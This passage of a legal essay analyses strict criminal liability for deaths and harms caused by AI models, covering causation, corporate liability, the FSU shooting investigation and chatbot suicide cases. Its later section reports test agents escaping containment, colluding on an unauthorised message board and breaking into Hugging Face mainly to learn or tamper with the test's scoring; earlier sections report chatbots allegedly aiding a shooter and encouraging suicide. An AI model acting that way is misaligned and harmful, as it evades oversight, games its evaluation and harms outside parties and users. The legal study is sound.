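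The MPC replaced the felony-murder rule with a presumption. Under section 210.2(1)(b), a reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Murder is a first-degree felony with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The section presumes both the recklessness and the indifference if the defendant was committing, attempting or fleeing from robbery, rape, arson, burglary, kidnapping or felonious escape. The jury may treat a robbery as sufficient evidence of recklessness, but under section 1.12(5) it must still be convinced of the recklessness beyond a reasonable doubt on all the evidence. If an alarm button killed the teller during a robbery, the robber could therefore argue that nobody would have expected it to.

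Only New Hampshire seems to have adopted this presumption. Hawaii went further and dropped felony murder. The commentary to its code, in the Hawaii Legislature's *Criminal Homicide*, criticizes the rule for removing the need to prove culpability about the death and so producing "anomalous results". A legislature writing an AI offence could use the Model Penal Code's method and presume recklessness when a company has knowingly broken a safety rule. A careful company could then try to persuade the jury that it was not reckless, which strict liability would not allow.

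### Criticism of these laws, and whether they deter

Critics of drug-death laws worry most about people who are with the victim during an overdose. The advocacy group NCAAR's *Drug-Induced Death Prosecutions in New Jersey* argues that the person most likely to call an ambulance is often someone prosecutors could charge. New Jersey protects callers from possession charges, but a caller who supplied the drug may still fear a homicide investigation. Similarly, if one confirmed death could make an AI company a felon, the company might investigate or record less when it receives early reports of injuries.

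There seems to be no good evidence that drug-death prosecutions prevent overdoses. The court in *Maldonado* required no such evidence, only a "conceivable rational basis" for thinking that the law would deter dealers. The evidence on whether the felony-murder rule deters is somewhat better and mostly discouraging. In a 2002 working paper, the law professor Anup Malani concluded from FBI crime data that the rule has a fairly small effect on the number of felonies and of deaths during them.

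One reason may be that few people know about the rule. *Abolishing Felony Murder* (2025) surveyed residents of Colorado and Maryland and found that the vast majority had not heard of it. Almost all respondents thought that a life sentence was unjustified in the examples they read, and most favoured less than six years. These findings are weak evidence about AI companies. A large developer has lawyers who would know about the sample offence, and it can test its product for longer before release. It might be deterred more easily than a heroin user buying for a friend, though nobody has tested that. It might also respond by leaving medicine altogether.

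Courts have recently been more willing to limit sentences for felony murder than to require proof of fault about the death. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court restricted life sentences for the offence in 2026 (Bolts, *sentencing reform*), and The Sentencing Project's *Pennsylvania faces court deadline with 1100 felony murder cases still unresolved* describes the legislature's efforts to respond.

### What these defendants had already done wrong

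Maldonado supplied heroin, Adams drove drunk for at least the third time, and the robber in the example was robbing a bank. Each chose to do something that would have been a crime even if nobody had died, and that everyone knows can kill. Liability is strict only for the death, which makes it what Simons calls "impure" strict liability. A sober driver who kills a pedestrian through no fault of her own commits none of these offences.

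The sample offence would convict an AI company in the same position as that sober driver. Releasing a general-purpose model is lawful, and the careful deployer broke no rule before the patient died. These precedents answer two objections to the sample offence, since American legislatures do punish deaths severely without proof of fault about the death, and courts mostly let them. But the precedents do not show that a legislature may, or should, do this to someone whose conduct was innocent until the death happened. The defence would quote *Maldonado* itself, because the reasoning in that case depends on what dealers know and choose to do.

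### A version that is strict only about the result

A drafter could bring the sample offence much closer to these crimes by requiring the company to break a safety rule first:

> "A developer or deployer who knowingly deploys a general-purpose AI model in breach of a safety duty imposed by statute commits a felony of the third degree if the breach causes death or serious bodily injury. The prosecution need not prove any culpable mental state about the death or injury."

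The prosecution would have to prove that a statute imposed a duty on this company, that the company breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. It would not have to prove that anyone foresaw the injury or should have foreseen it. In a state with section 2.05 of the MPC, a legislature that put the offence outside the criminal code would also have to specify that the section does not reduce the offence's grade.

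Suppose a statute required deployers of medical software to test it on a set of sample prescriptions before launch. The careful deployer ran those tests, so it would be acquitted. The deployer whose staff never tested a dose would be guilty if it knew it had skipped the tests and if the tests would have caught the error. Its staff's sincere belief that such a fluent model could not get a number wrong would be no defence. The product lead who ignored the confusion between milligrams and micrograms would have complied with the statute if it required testing but did not require acting on the results. The prosecution would then need a different offence, even though she is the most culpable of the three.

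"Knowingly" would cause disputes here too. The state would argue that the company only had to know the facts, for example that nobody ran the tests. The company would cite *Liparota*, the food stamp case, and argue that it had to know it was breaking the law. A drafter who wants the state's reading should write "knowing the facts that constitute the breach".

It also matters that the breach, not just the deployment, must cause the injury. If the offence said only "and death results", a company that filed a safety report a week late could be guilty of a felony over a death that filing on time would not have prevented. This would repeat the result in *Fearick*, but with a longer sentence. The Texas approach to drunk driving avoids this problem but makes the trial harder.

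The due process argument against this version is much weaker than against the original, because a company that knowingly breaks a safety statute is neither passive nor surprised that the law regulates it. But the argument's strength depends on the duty. As in Simons's example of the match in the forest, a legislature could make the duty so trivial that breaking it deserves a small fine at most, and then impose five years in prison for the death.

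### Which AI safety duties could serve as the base

Few existing duties fit the dosing case. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must address catastrophic risks, defined as those that could, in one incident, kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. A wrong dose for one patient falls outside that definition. Because each company writes its own framework, making it a felony to break one would also be harshest on the companies that had promised the most. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims and limits.

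Narrower statutes are more promising. California's SB 243 prohibits operators from offering companion chatbots without maintaining a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If an operator knowingly had no protocol and a user died after a conversation that a protocol would have stopped, the facts would fit the redrafted offence well, apart from the First Amendment objection. Since 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional. Texas's 2025 AI statute is less useful to a prosecutor because it prohibits systems intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm or crime, so the state would still have to prove intent.

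For the medication tool itself, the best candidate is a federal duty. Many medical devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration before anyone may sell them, and software can be a device. A tool that sets a pump directly is very probably a device, but one that recommends a dose to a nurse may be exempt if she can independently check the basis of the recommendation. Congress could attach the new felony to this duty more easily than a state could, because federal law restricts what states may require of medical devices.

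A legislature dissatisfied with these options could write a new duty, and would have to choose how specific to make it. If the statute required named tests, companies would know what to do, but the duty would not cover dangers that nobody had thought of when the statute passed. A duty to "take reasonable care" would cover those dangers. But a jury deciding whether a company had broken it would be deciding whether the company was negligent, so the offence would no longer be strict in substance.

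## Proving that an AI model caused the injury

A legislature can remove the requirement to prove fault from an offence and still require proof of causation. Under the sample offence, the prosecution would still have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the model caused the death or serious injury. Causation would be the main dispute in many trials, since the company would struggle to deny that it had released or deployed the model, or that the death or injury had occurred.

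### Whether the patient would have lived without the tool

Section 2.03(1) starts with but-for causation, under which conduct causes a result only if the result would not have occurred without it. Suppose the tool in the dosing case displayed ten times the correct dose of an opioid and a nurse gave that dose. The jury would have to decide whether the patient would have lived if the deployer had never switched the tool on. The defence might argue that the patient was already dying, or that a tired nurse working from a paper chart would have made the same mistake.

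The pharmacist's approval of the dose makes no difference at this step, because a death can have many but-for causes. Here they include the developer's release of the model, the deployer's launch of the tool and the pharmacist's approval. It also doesn't help the company that its tool makes fewer mistakes than nurses do. If a nurse would have given this patient the right dose, the tool is a cause of his death, however many other patients it saved.

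Prosecutors would need a record of what the model produced. Because a model's answers vary, an expert who enters the same prescription a year later may get the correct dose. If the deployer kept no logs and the nurse remembered nothing, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the tool displayed the wrong dose.

### What "a probable consequence" means

But-for causation covers too many cases to be the only test. Suppose a man stays at home for five extra minutes to read a chatbot's accurate advice about a rash, then goes out and a bus kills him. Without the chatbot, he would have crossed the road earlier and lived. For offences that require fault, the MPC excludes deaths like this by comparing what happened with what the defendant intended, foresaw or should have foreseen. An offence that imposes strict liability for the death requires no mental state about it, so a court can't make that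 comparison. Section 2.03(4) therefore requires the result to be "a probable consequence of the actor's conduct". The American Law Institute's explanatory notes describe this as "a minimal protection against the limitless extrapolation of liability without fault".

A drafter could easily overlook this limit. In a state that has enacted section 2.03(4), the limit applies even if a statute requires no mental state and keeps the offence a felony. The legislature can exclude it, as New Jersey did for drug deaths by substituting its own test of remoteness. If drug deals end in death as rarely as defence counsel in *Maldonado* guessed, requiring the death to be probable might have defeated most prosecutions.

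The MPC does not define "probable", which in ordinary speech means more likely than not. On that reading, section 2.03(4) would require a greater danger than recklessness does, because a risk can be "substantial" at well below 50 per cent. A deployer that knowingly ran a one-in-ten risk of killing a patient could be guilty of a crime of recklessness but not of the strict liability offence, which the legislature created to make convictions easier.

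"Probable" could instead mean foreseeable, as it often does when judges speak of the "natural and probable consequences" of an act. The MPC's usage gives this reading some support. In section 2.03(3), which covers recklessness and negligence, the "probable result" is the outcome that the defendant risked, which need not have been more likely than not. But a foreseeability test would restore part of what the legislature removed. The jury would decide much the same question as in a negligence trial, except that the prosecution would not have to prove a gross deviation from reasonable care.

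### One fatal error in ten million consultations

Both readings are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the same model answers so many questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes one fatal error in ten million medical consultations. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one death in *n* consultations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of a fatal error in one consultation.

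| Consultations | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001% |
| 200,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 7 million | 0.7 | 50% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If 300 million people used a popular model every day and one in a hundred of them asked it a medical question, it would pass seven million consultations on the third day. Yet the chance that any one consultation ends in a death would still be one in ten million.

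Whether a death is "probable" depends on what counts as the company's conduct. Releasing the model was almost certain to lead to a death somewhere, but answering one patient's question was extremely unlikely to lead to that patient's death.

The text of the MPC supports treating the model's release as the relevant act. Section 1.13 defines an "act" as a bodily movement, and people at the company move their bodies when they train a model, release it or switch on a tool, but not when the model answers a question. The same section allows "conduct" to include a series of acts and omissions, so a prosecutor could also count every later update and every decision to keep the service running as part of the conduct.

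The company could reply that the "actual result" is the death of this particular patient, which was improbable even if it was probable that some patient would die. Sections 2.03(2) and (3) expressly disregard the fact that a different person was hurt, but section 2.03(4) contains no such rule. The state would answer that the sample offence prohibits causing death and that the victim's identity is not an element. The state's argument seems stronger.

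The company's stronger argument is about the purpose of section 2.03(4). If release is the conduct and "probable" means more likely than not, the section protects almost nobody who makes a popular product, and it can favour the developer of the more dangerous of two models. If a model makes one fatal error in ten million consultations and handles 100 million, its developer is almost certain to cause a death. If another developer's model is a hundred times more dangerous but handles only 10,000, the chance of a death is about one in ten. On this reading, a court could convict only the first developer, whose model is safer.

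Treating the single output as the conduct has a different weakness, because the parties can describe the output differently. The company would describe it as answering a question about a dose, which almost never kills anyone, while the prosecutor would describe it as displaying a tenfold overdose of an opioid, which might often be fatal.

### Both readings in the dosing case

Suppose hospitals use the careful deployer's tool for 200,000 doses a year, with the same rate of fatal errors. If the conduct is switching the tool on, the chance of a death in the first year is about 2 per cent, and the tool would have to run for about thirty-five years before a death became more likely than not. The deployer has a good defence if "probable" means more likely than not, but a much weaker one if it means foreseeable, since everyone who sells medication software knows that wrong doses can kill.

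The developer is in a worse position under the first meaning if its model also answers millions of medical questions elsewhere. The developer would ask the court to count only the consultations that took place through this tool. That request is reasonable, but section 2.03(4) contains no rule for choosing which uses to count.

The product lead who shipped a tool she knew sometimes confused units would lose under either meaning if the errors were common enough. At one fatal error in every 10,000 doses, the hospitals could expect twenty deaths a year.

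If the conduct is the single output, the outcome depends on the point from which the court measures the probability of death. If it measures from before the tool answers, the chance is one in ten million, and the careful deployer would very probably be acquitted. If it measures from when a lethal figure is on the screen, the chance depends on the pharmacist's check. If pharmacists catch nine such errors in ten, a lethal figure leads to a death at most one time in ten, so having required the check helps the deployer. Without a check, death may well be probable.

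The most defensible reading is probably that the conduct is putting the model to the use in which the injury occurred, and that this kind of death must have been foreseeable from that use. This fits the definition of an act and avoids punishing a developer merely because its model is popular. But it would give the careful deployer little protection, because a wrong dose is the kind of accident people expect from medication software. The foreseeability requirement would matter more where a user decides to do harm.

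### The Florida State University shooting

The people who acted after the model in the dosing case were trying to help the patient, but the person who acted after the chatbot in the fatal shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 allegedly meant to kill. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on his choice of weapon and ammunition, on whether a gun would work well at close quarters, and on the place and hour at which he would find the most people to shoot. Martin reported for the Associated Press that authorities also say it told him an attack can get more media attention if children are involved.

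Florida Attorney General Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be charged as "a principal in first-degree murder" (Gold, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*, 2026). According to the Attorney General's summary of Florida law, someone who "aids, abets, or counsels" another person in a crime may be a principal and is just as responsible as the perpetrator. His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats of harm and on reporting crimes to the police. Uthmeier acknowledged that he was not certain whether OpenAI was criminally liable (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

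OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers, that the information "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", and that the chatbot did not encourage illegal activity. The company called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. It also said that after the shooting it gave information about the suspect's account to law enforcement.

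The investigation was still open on 8 September 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*), and Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI by early December. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty (ABC News, *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*). The court has postponed his trial to June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*).

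The state's civil suit, which dates to 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*), covers more than the shooting. Florida accuses the defendants, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The claims include deceptive trade practices, failure to warn and public nuisance (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). On 28 September Florida asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Proof that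 OpenAI suppressed warnings would be evidence of fault, but it would not show that any particular answer caused the shooting.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in May, and a survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

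### Why an accomplice must want the crime to happen

Uthmeier's comparison of ChatGPT to a person shows the main weakness of the accomplice theory. ChatGPT is not a legal person, so it cannot be a murderer or an accomplice. The state would have to charge OpenAI or its staff, and would ordinarily have to prove that someone at the company wanted to help the crime succeed. Section 2.06(3)(a) of the MPC requires an accomplice to act "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the commission of the offense".

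Without that requirement, ordinary businesses would become accomplices to their customers' crimes. A phone company knows that some callers are arranging burglaries, and a hardware shop knows that a few customers will use its crowbars to break into buildings.

Just Security compares two prosecutions of companies whose customers broke the law. Managers of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution ads, had staff edit the ads to hide what they were selling and coach advertisers on evading moderation. Two managers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three others. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after officials warned it that the pharmacies were illegal, but it treated them like any other customer. The government dropped its case four days into the trial. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the Supreme Court likewise required "conscious, voluntary,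 and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

Just Security draws three factors from the Backpage and FedEx cases: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company built its business around them. The alleged advice on guns and timing was detailed, which favours the prosecution. But a model gave the advice, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the conversation as it happened. The service also helps hundreds of millions of people with lawful tasks, and OpenAI did not design it to attract people planning murders. On the facts public so far, OpenAI looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

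### What a strict liability offence would change

The sample offence would not require purpose, because the company would be guilty of its own offence, causing a death through its model, rather than of helping someone else commit murder.

In exchange, the prosecution would have to prove causation, which accomplice law largely does not require. Under the MPC, a person who aids or attempts to aid a crime with the required purpose is an accomplice, even if the perpetrator would have committed it without that person's help. Under the sample offence, the prosecution would have to prove that the victims would have lived if ChatGPT had not given its answers.

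OpenAI's statement about public sources then becomes a defence on causation. If Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine, he might have carried out the same attack. He was also a student at the university and may have known when the area around the student union was busy. The state could answer that the offence concerns the deaths of two particular men, and that if ChatGPT's advice changed the time or place of the attack, those men might have been somewhere else had he attacked without it. According to Michigan Public, court filings in Ikner's case show that more than 200 AI messages are in evidence. The messages can show what he asked and when, but it would be hard to prove from them what he would have done without the answers.

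The state would also have to prove that the deaths were a probable consequence of OpenAI's conduct. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for causing a crime that another adult freely and knowingly chose to commit. Section 2.03(4) contains no express rule about such choices, so the argument would again depend on what counts as the conduct. If the conduct was releasing ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people, it was foreseeable that somebody would use it to plan violence. The deaths would be harder to call a probable consequence of answering one student's questions about guns, since most people who ask such questions never shoot anyone.

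A shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 suggests a third description of the conduct. An 18-year-old woman killed eight people after planning the attack for months with ChatGPT, according to the authorities. OpenAI had closed her account months earlier for breaking its rules, and she opened another one. The company said it did not alert the police because a human reviewer "did not identify credible and imminent planning". A prosecutor with similar facts could define the conduct as continuing to serve, or failing to report, a user whom staff had already identified as dangerous. Such a user is far more likely than a random one to commit violence, though the probability may still be below 50%.

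If the prosecutor relied only on the failure to report, the MPC's rule on omissions would require the prosecutor to point to a law that required the company to call the police. Relying on the second account would raise the question of whether the company could have recognized her.

### When the user is the person who dies

In the suicide cases, the person who makes the final choice is also the victim. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes two such cases. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died in 2024 after discussing suicide with a Character.AI chatbot, and a 23-year-old man in Texas died in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Messages from both chatbots appear to encourage the user to go ahead with suicide.

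The argument about public sources is weaker here. A search engine can supply a fact about ammunition, but it does not ordinarily respond to a person's hesitation by telling him that he is ready. But many users in such conversations were suicidal before they opened the chatbot, and the person who could best explain what influenced him is dead. The conversations may also contain conflicting messages. In a suit over another Florida man's suicide, Google replied that its Gemini chatbot had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A jury could not judge causation fairly from one message, so the MPC's broad definition of conduct, which can cover a series of acts, suits these cases better than a focus on a single output.

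Suicide is rare among chatbot users, but the risk is much higher for a user who has just described a plan. Encouraging that user could make his death probable in the sense of foreseeable, and perhaps even more likely than not.

Courts and legislatures have been cautious about convicting anyone of homicide for another person's suicide. Section 210.5 of the MPC allows it only where the defendant purposely caused the suicide by force, duress or deception, and treats purposely aiding or soliciting a suicide as a separate offence. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts' highest court upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. The trial judge had relied on her telling him to resume the attempt after he stopped. The worst chatbot transcripts are similar, but Carter knew what her boyfriend was doing, and the court found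 her conduct wanton or reckless. It did not have to decide whether words could cause a suicide under an offence that required no fault.

### The prosecutors' letters of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition of state and local prosecutors, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies. Twenty-one prosecuting attorneys signed the letters, including all five New York City district attorneys. According to AsiaOne, they asked for five safeguards. Chatbots would refuse to give information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun. If a user interested in firearms showed violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot would start a crisis protocol that the user could not undo by calling the conversation role play. People would review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis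 teams. The companies would also publish their firearm safety policies in one place and audit them.

The letters contain requests for meetings and no threats of charges, but they could matter in a later trial. A company that received one would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a shooting or suicide involving its chatbot. The proposed safeguards would also give the jury specific questions to consider, such as whether the victim would have lived if the chatbot had stopped answering when the user described a plan. The letters do not impose a legal duty to adopt any of the safeguards.

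## Which companies and officers could be convicted

Prosecutors who prove that a model caused a patient's death must also prove who committed the offence. A company acts only through people, so criminal law needs a rule about whose conduct counts as the company's. The federal rule is broad, and the MPC's is narrower for most crimes.

### Whose conduct counts as the company's

Federal courts apply respondeat superior, under which a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved the rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), where traffic managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar shipper. The employee can be junior, and a company policy against the crime is no defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld the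 company's conviction even though a hotel's purchasing agent had acted against his superiors' instructions when he threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association.

Section 2.07(1) of the MPC gives prosecutors three routes to convicting a corporation. The first relies on the conduct of any employee or agent acting within the scope of the job, but it covers only violations and offences outside the criminal code for which the legislature plainly intended corporate liability. The second covers failures to perform a specific duty that the law imposes on corporations. The third covers other crimes and requires that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorized, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. A high managerial agent is an officer, or someone with duties so responsible that his conduct may fairly be assumed to represent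 company policy.

If the legislature put the sample offence in a separate AI statute, the offence's reference to developers and deployers would probably show that the legislature meant it to apply to corporations. The deployer could then be convicted on the basis of what the engineer did in switching on the medication tool. If the offence were a felony in the criminal code instead, the prosecution would have to prove that somebody senior was involved. That would be easy if the board approved the launch, but harder if a small team added the model to an existing product in a routine update.

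Some deployers could not be convicted at all, because Section 2.07(4) excludes entities that a government agency organizes to carry out a government programme. These could include a state-run hospital that built its own medication tool.

### A careful company loses its defence

Under section 2.07(2), courts must assume that the legislature meant an absolute liability offence to apply to corporations unless the contrary plainly appears. Under section 2.07(5), a company prosecuted under the first route can ordinarily avoid conviction by proving that the senior manager responsible used due diligence to prevent the offence, but this defence does not apply to "an offense for which absolute liability has been imposed". In the dosing case, the careful deployer's records of many thousands of tests could help at sentencing, but they would not prevent a conviction.

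The drafters expected a company to lose the defence in section 2.07(5) only when a fine was at stake. The American Law Institute's explanatory note says that section 2.05 remains "fully applicable", so the company would usually be guilty only of a violation. But if a legislature overrides that downgrade and does not mention section 2.07(5), the company faces a felony conviction without the defence. A legislature that doesn't want this result has to write a defence into the new statute.

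The text is less clear when a prosecutor charges negligence to obtain the higher grade under section 2.05(2)(b). The state could argue that the defence is unavailable because the statute still imposes absolute liability. The company would answer that this conviction rests on fault. The company's reading makes more sense, because under the state's reading the company would face the heavier penalty without the defence.

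### Why the model is not the company's agent

Under section 2.07(4) of the Model Penal Code, a company's agents are its directors, officers, employees and any other "person authorized to act" for it. In the Code, a "person" can be a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. An AI model is none of these, so its output is not obviously the company's act.

The definition hardly matters for the sample offence, because the relevant conduct is what people at the company did, and the model's output is part of how that conduct caused the death. Prosecutors would not have to treat the model as an employee, just as they would not have to treat a crane as one if it fell on someone. The definition matters much more for crimes that prohibit a particular act, such as breaking into a computer.

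### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but agents stuck on very hard tasks found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers.

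METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer or tamper with it. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage.

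Nobody was physically injured, but Hugging Face lost control of several servers, some private data and credentials for its messaging system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also entered the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service.

OpenAI's staff had some warning. One internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted on-call staff to suspicious activity, and they decided the evaluation did not have to stop, Axios reports. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the affected system and testing resumed. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for that response did not know the board existed or understand how significant the agents' communication was. It also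 found that monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### Why no existing offence clearly fitted

A person who did what the agents did would very probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the Act punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended any agent to access Hugging Face's computers.

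Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest a way around this in their note *AI Gone Rogue*. One provision punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that testing a powerful hacking model with reduced safeguards and a connection to the outside world could be reckless. That may well be right, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

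The main precedent that Cohen and colleagues cite does not fill this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers. Morris intended the program to enter other people's computers but misjudged how fast it would copy itself, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. Cohen and colleagues also cite a civil suit over a Porsche software update that damaged cars, but Porsche had sent that update deliberately.

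No court has yet decided how to find intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A federal appeals court ruled on 5 August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the Act against the AI company Perplexity, but Perplexity's agents were acting for human users. An executive order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers, but it cannot remove the Act's requirement that a defendant act "intentionally".

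Respondeat superior does not help much either. As Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains, corporate guilt depends on the "wrongful intent of specific employees". But in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit allowed a jury to add together what several employees knew. If a jury combined the knowledge of the team in May, the staff on call in June and the managers in July, it might find that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving, but it would still not find that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face.

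The MPC's third route would be harder still, because somebody senior must have "recklessly tolerated" the crime. The on-call staff were probably not high managerial agents, and the leaders say they did not see the danger. English law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to release such a system negligently or recklessly.

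The court cases so far are civil. California sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and one of at least 80 such incidents. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has. An earlier private suit alleges that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls that suit meritless.

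### Diamantis's proposal to treat AI systems as employees

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, had proposed a remedy for this kind of gap before the intrusion. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he argues that the law should treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's conduct as it is for a human employee's. Otherwise, he warns, a company could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software.

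His earlier article, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), deals with mental states. Some philosophers think that a notebook or calculator can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it enough. Diamantis adapts this idea to companies and argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what its servers store and intending what its automated systems decide.

OpenAI probably meets his test for employment. It trained the agents, set their tasks, could end the runs and wanted the results for its own research. OpenAI could argue that it had lost control and that the agents had abandoned their job, which can take a human employee's conduct outside the scope of employment. But the agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them, just as a salesman who bribes a customer to meet his target is still doing his employer's work.

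Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls the proposal elegant but objects that it ignores the quality of the company's safeguards. If the AI system's conduct and state of mind are attributed to the company, a careful company is as guilty as a careless one. The criticism is fair, but the federal rule for human employees has the same weakness, as the Hilton case shows.

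He also doubts that prosecutors could prove a mental state. As he describes it, Diamantis would infer one from patterns of injurious conduct, which may be difficult and expensive to establish. The Hugging Face investigation had better evidence than most, because the agents had written out their reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", others refused to take part, and at least one treated a message from another agent as permission. A court would have to decide which of the hundreds of agents' reasoning counted as OpenAI's mental state. Slabe would avoid the problem by creating an offence of failing to prevent serious harm, with a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions.

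In any state that uses the MPC's definition of an agent, the legislature would have to change the text to cover software, because judges could hardly read "person" to include software in order to convict someone. It would also need a rule for cases where two companies control and benefit from the same model, as in the dosing case. Neither change would be necessary for a death under the sample offence.

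### If the agents had disrupted a hospital

Hall reports in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health care records during an internal test. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that OpenAI agents accessed the websites of 55 organisations, including the Mayo Clinic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though most of the data was public. These incidents involved information, not equipment that keeps patients alive.

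Suppose instead that AI agents looking for answers to a test enter a hospital's network and crash its medication records system. A nurse who cannot see a patient's allergies gives him the wrong drug, and he dies.

Existing law would fit this case better than it fitted the real one. Manslaughter and negligent homicide prohibit causing a death by any means, so the prosecution would not have to prove that anyone intended to access the hospital's computers. Under the MPC, it would have to prove recklessness about the risk of death for manslaughter, or negligence for negligent homicide, which is a third-degree felony like the sample offence. The on-call staff's decision to let an evaluation continue would become important evidence.

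Convicting the company would remain difficult. Because homicide is defined in the criminal code, the MPC would require a high managerial agent to have been involved. A prosecutor might argue that a senior manager was grossly negligent in approving the tests without adequate monitoring. The manager would respond that the agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment that had been tested. The computer fraud statute provides longer sentences when an intrusion causes death, but only if someone committed the underlying crime, so prosecutors would again have to prove intentional access.

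The sample offence would avoid these questions. It applies to a developer "whose" model causes a death, even if the developer never released it. If the offence covered only companies that "knowingly deploy" a model, OpenAI would say that an internal test is not a deployment. Slabe's draft expressly includes internal use.

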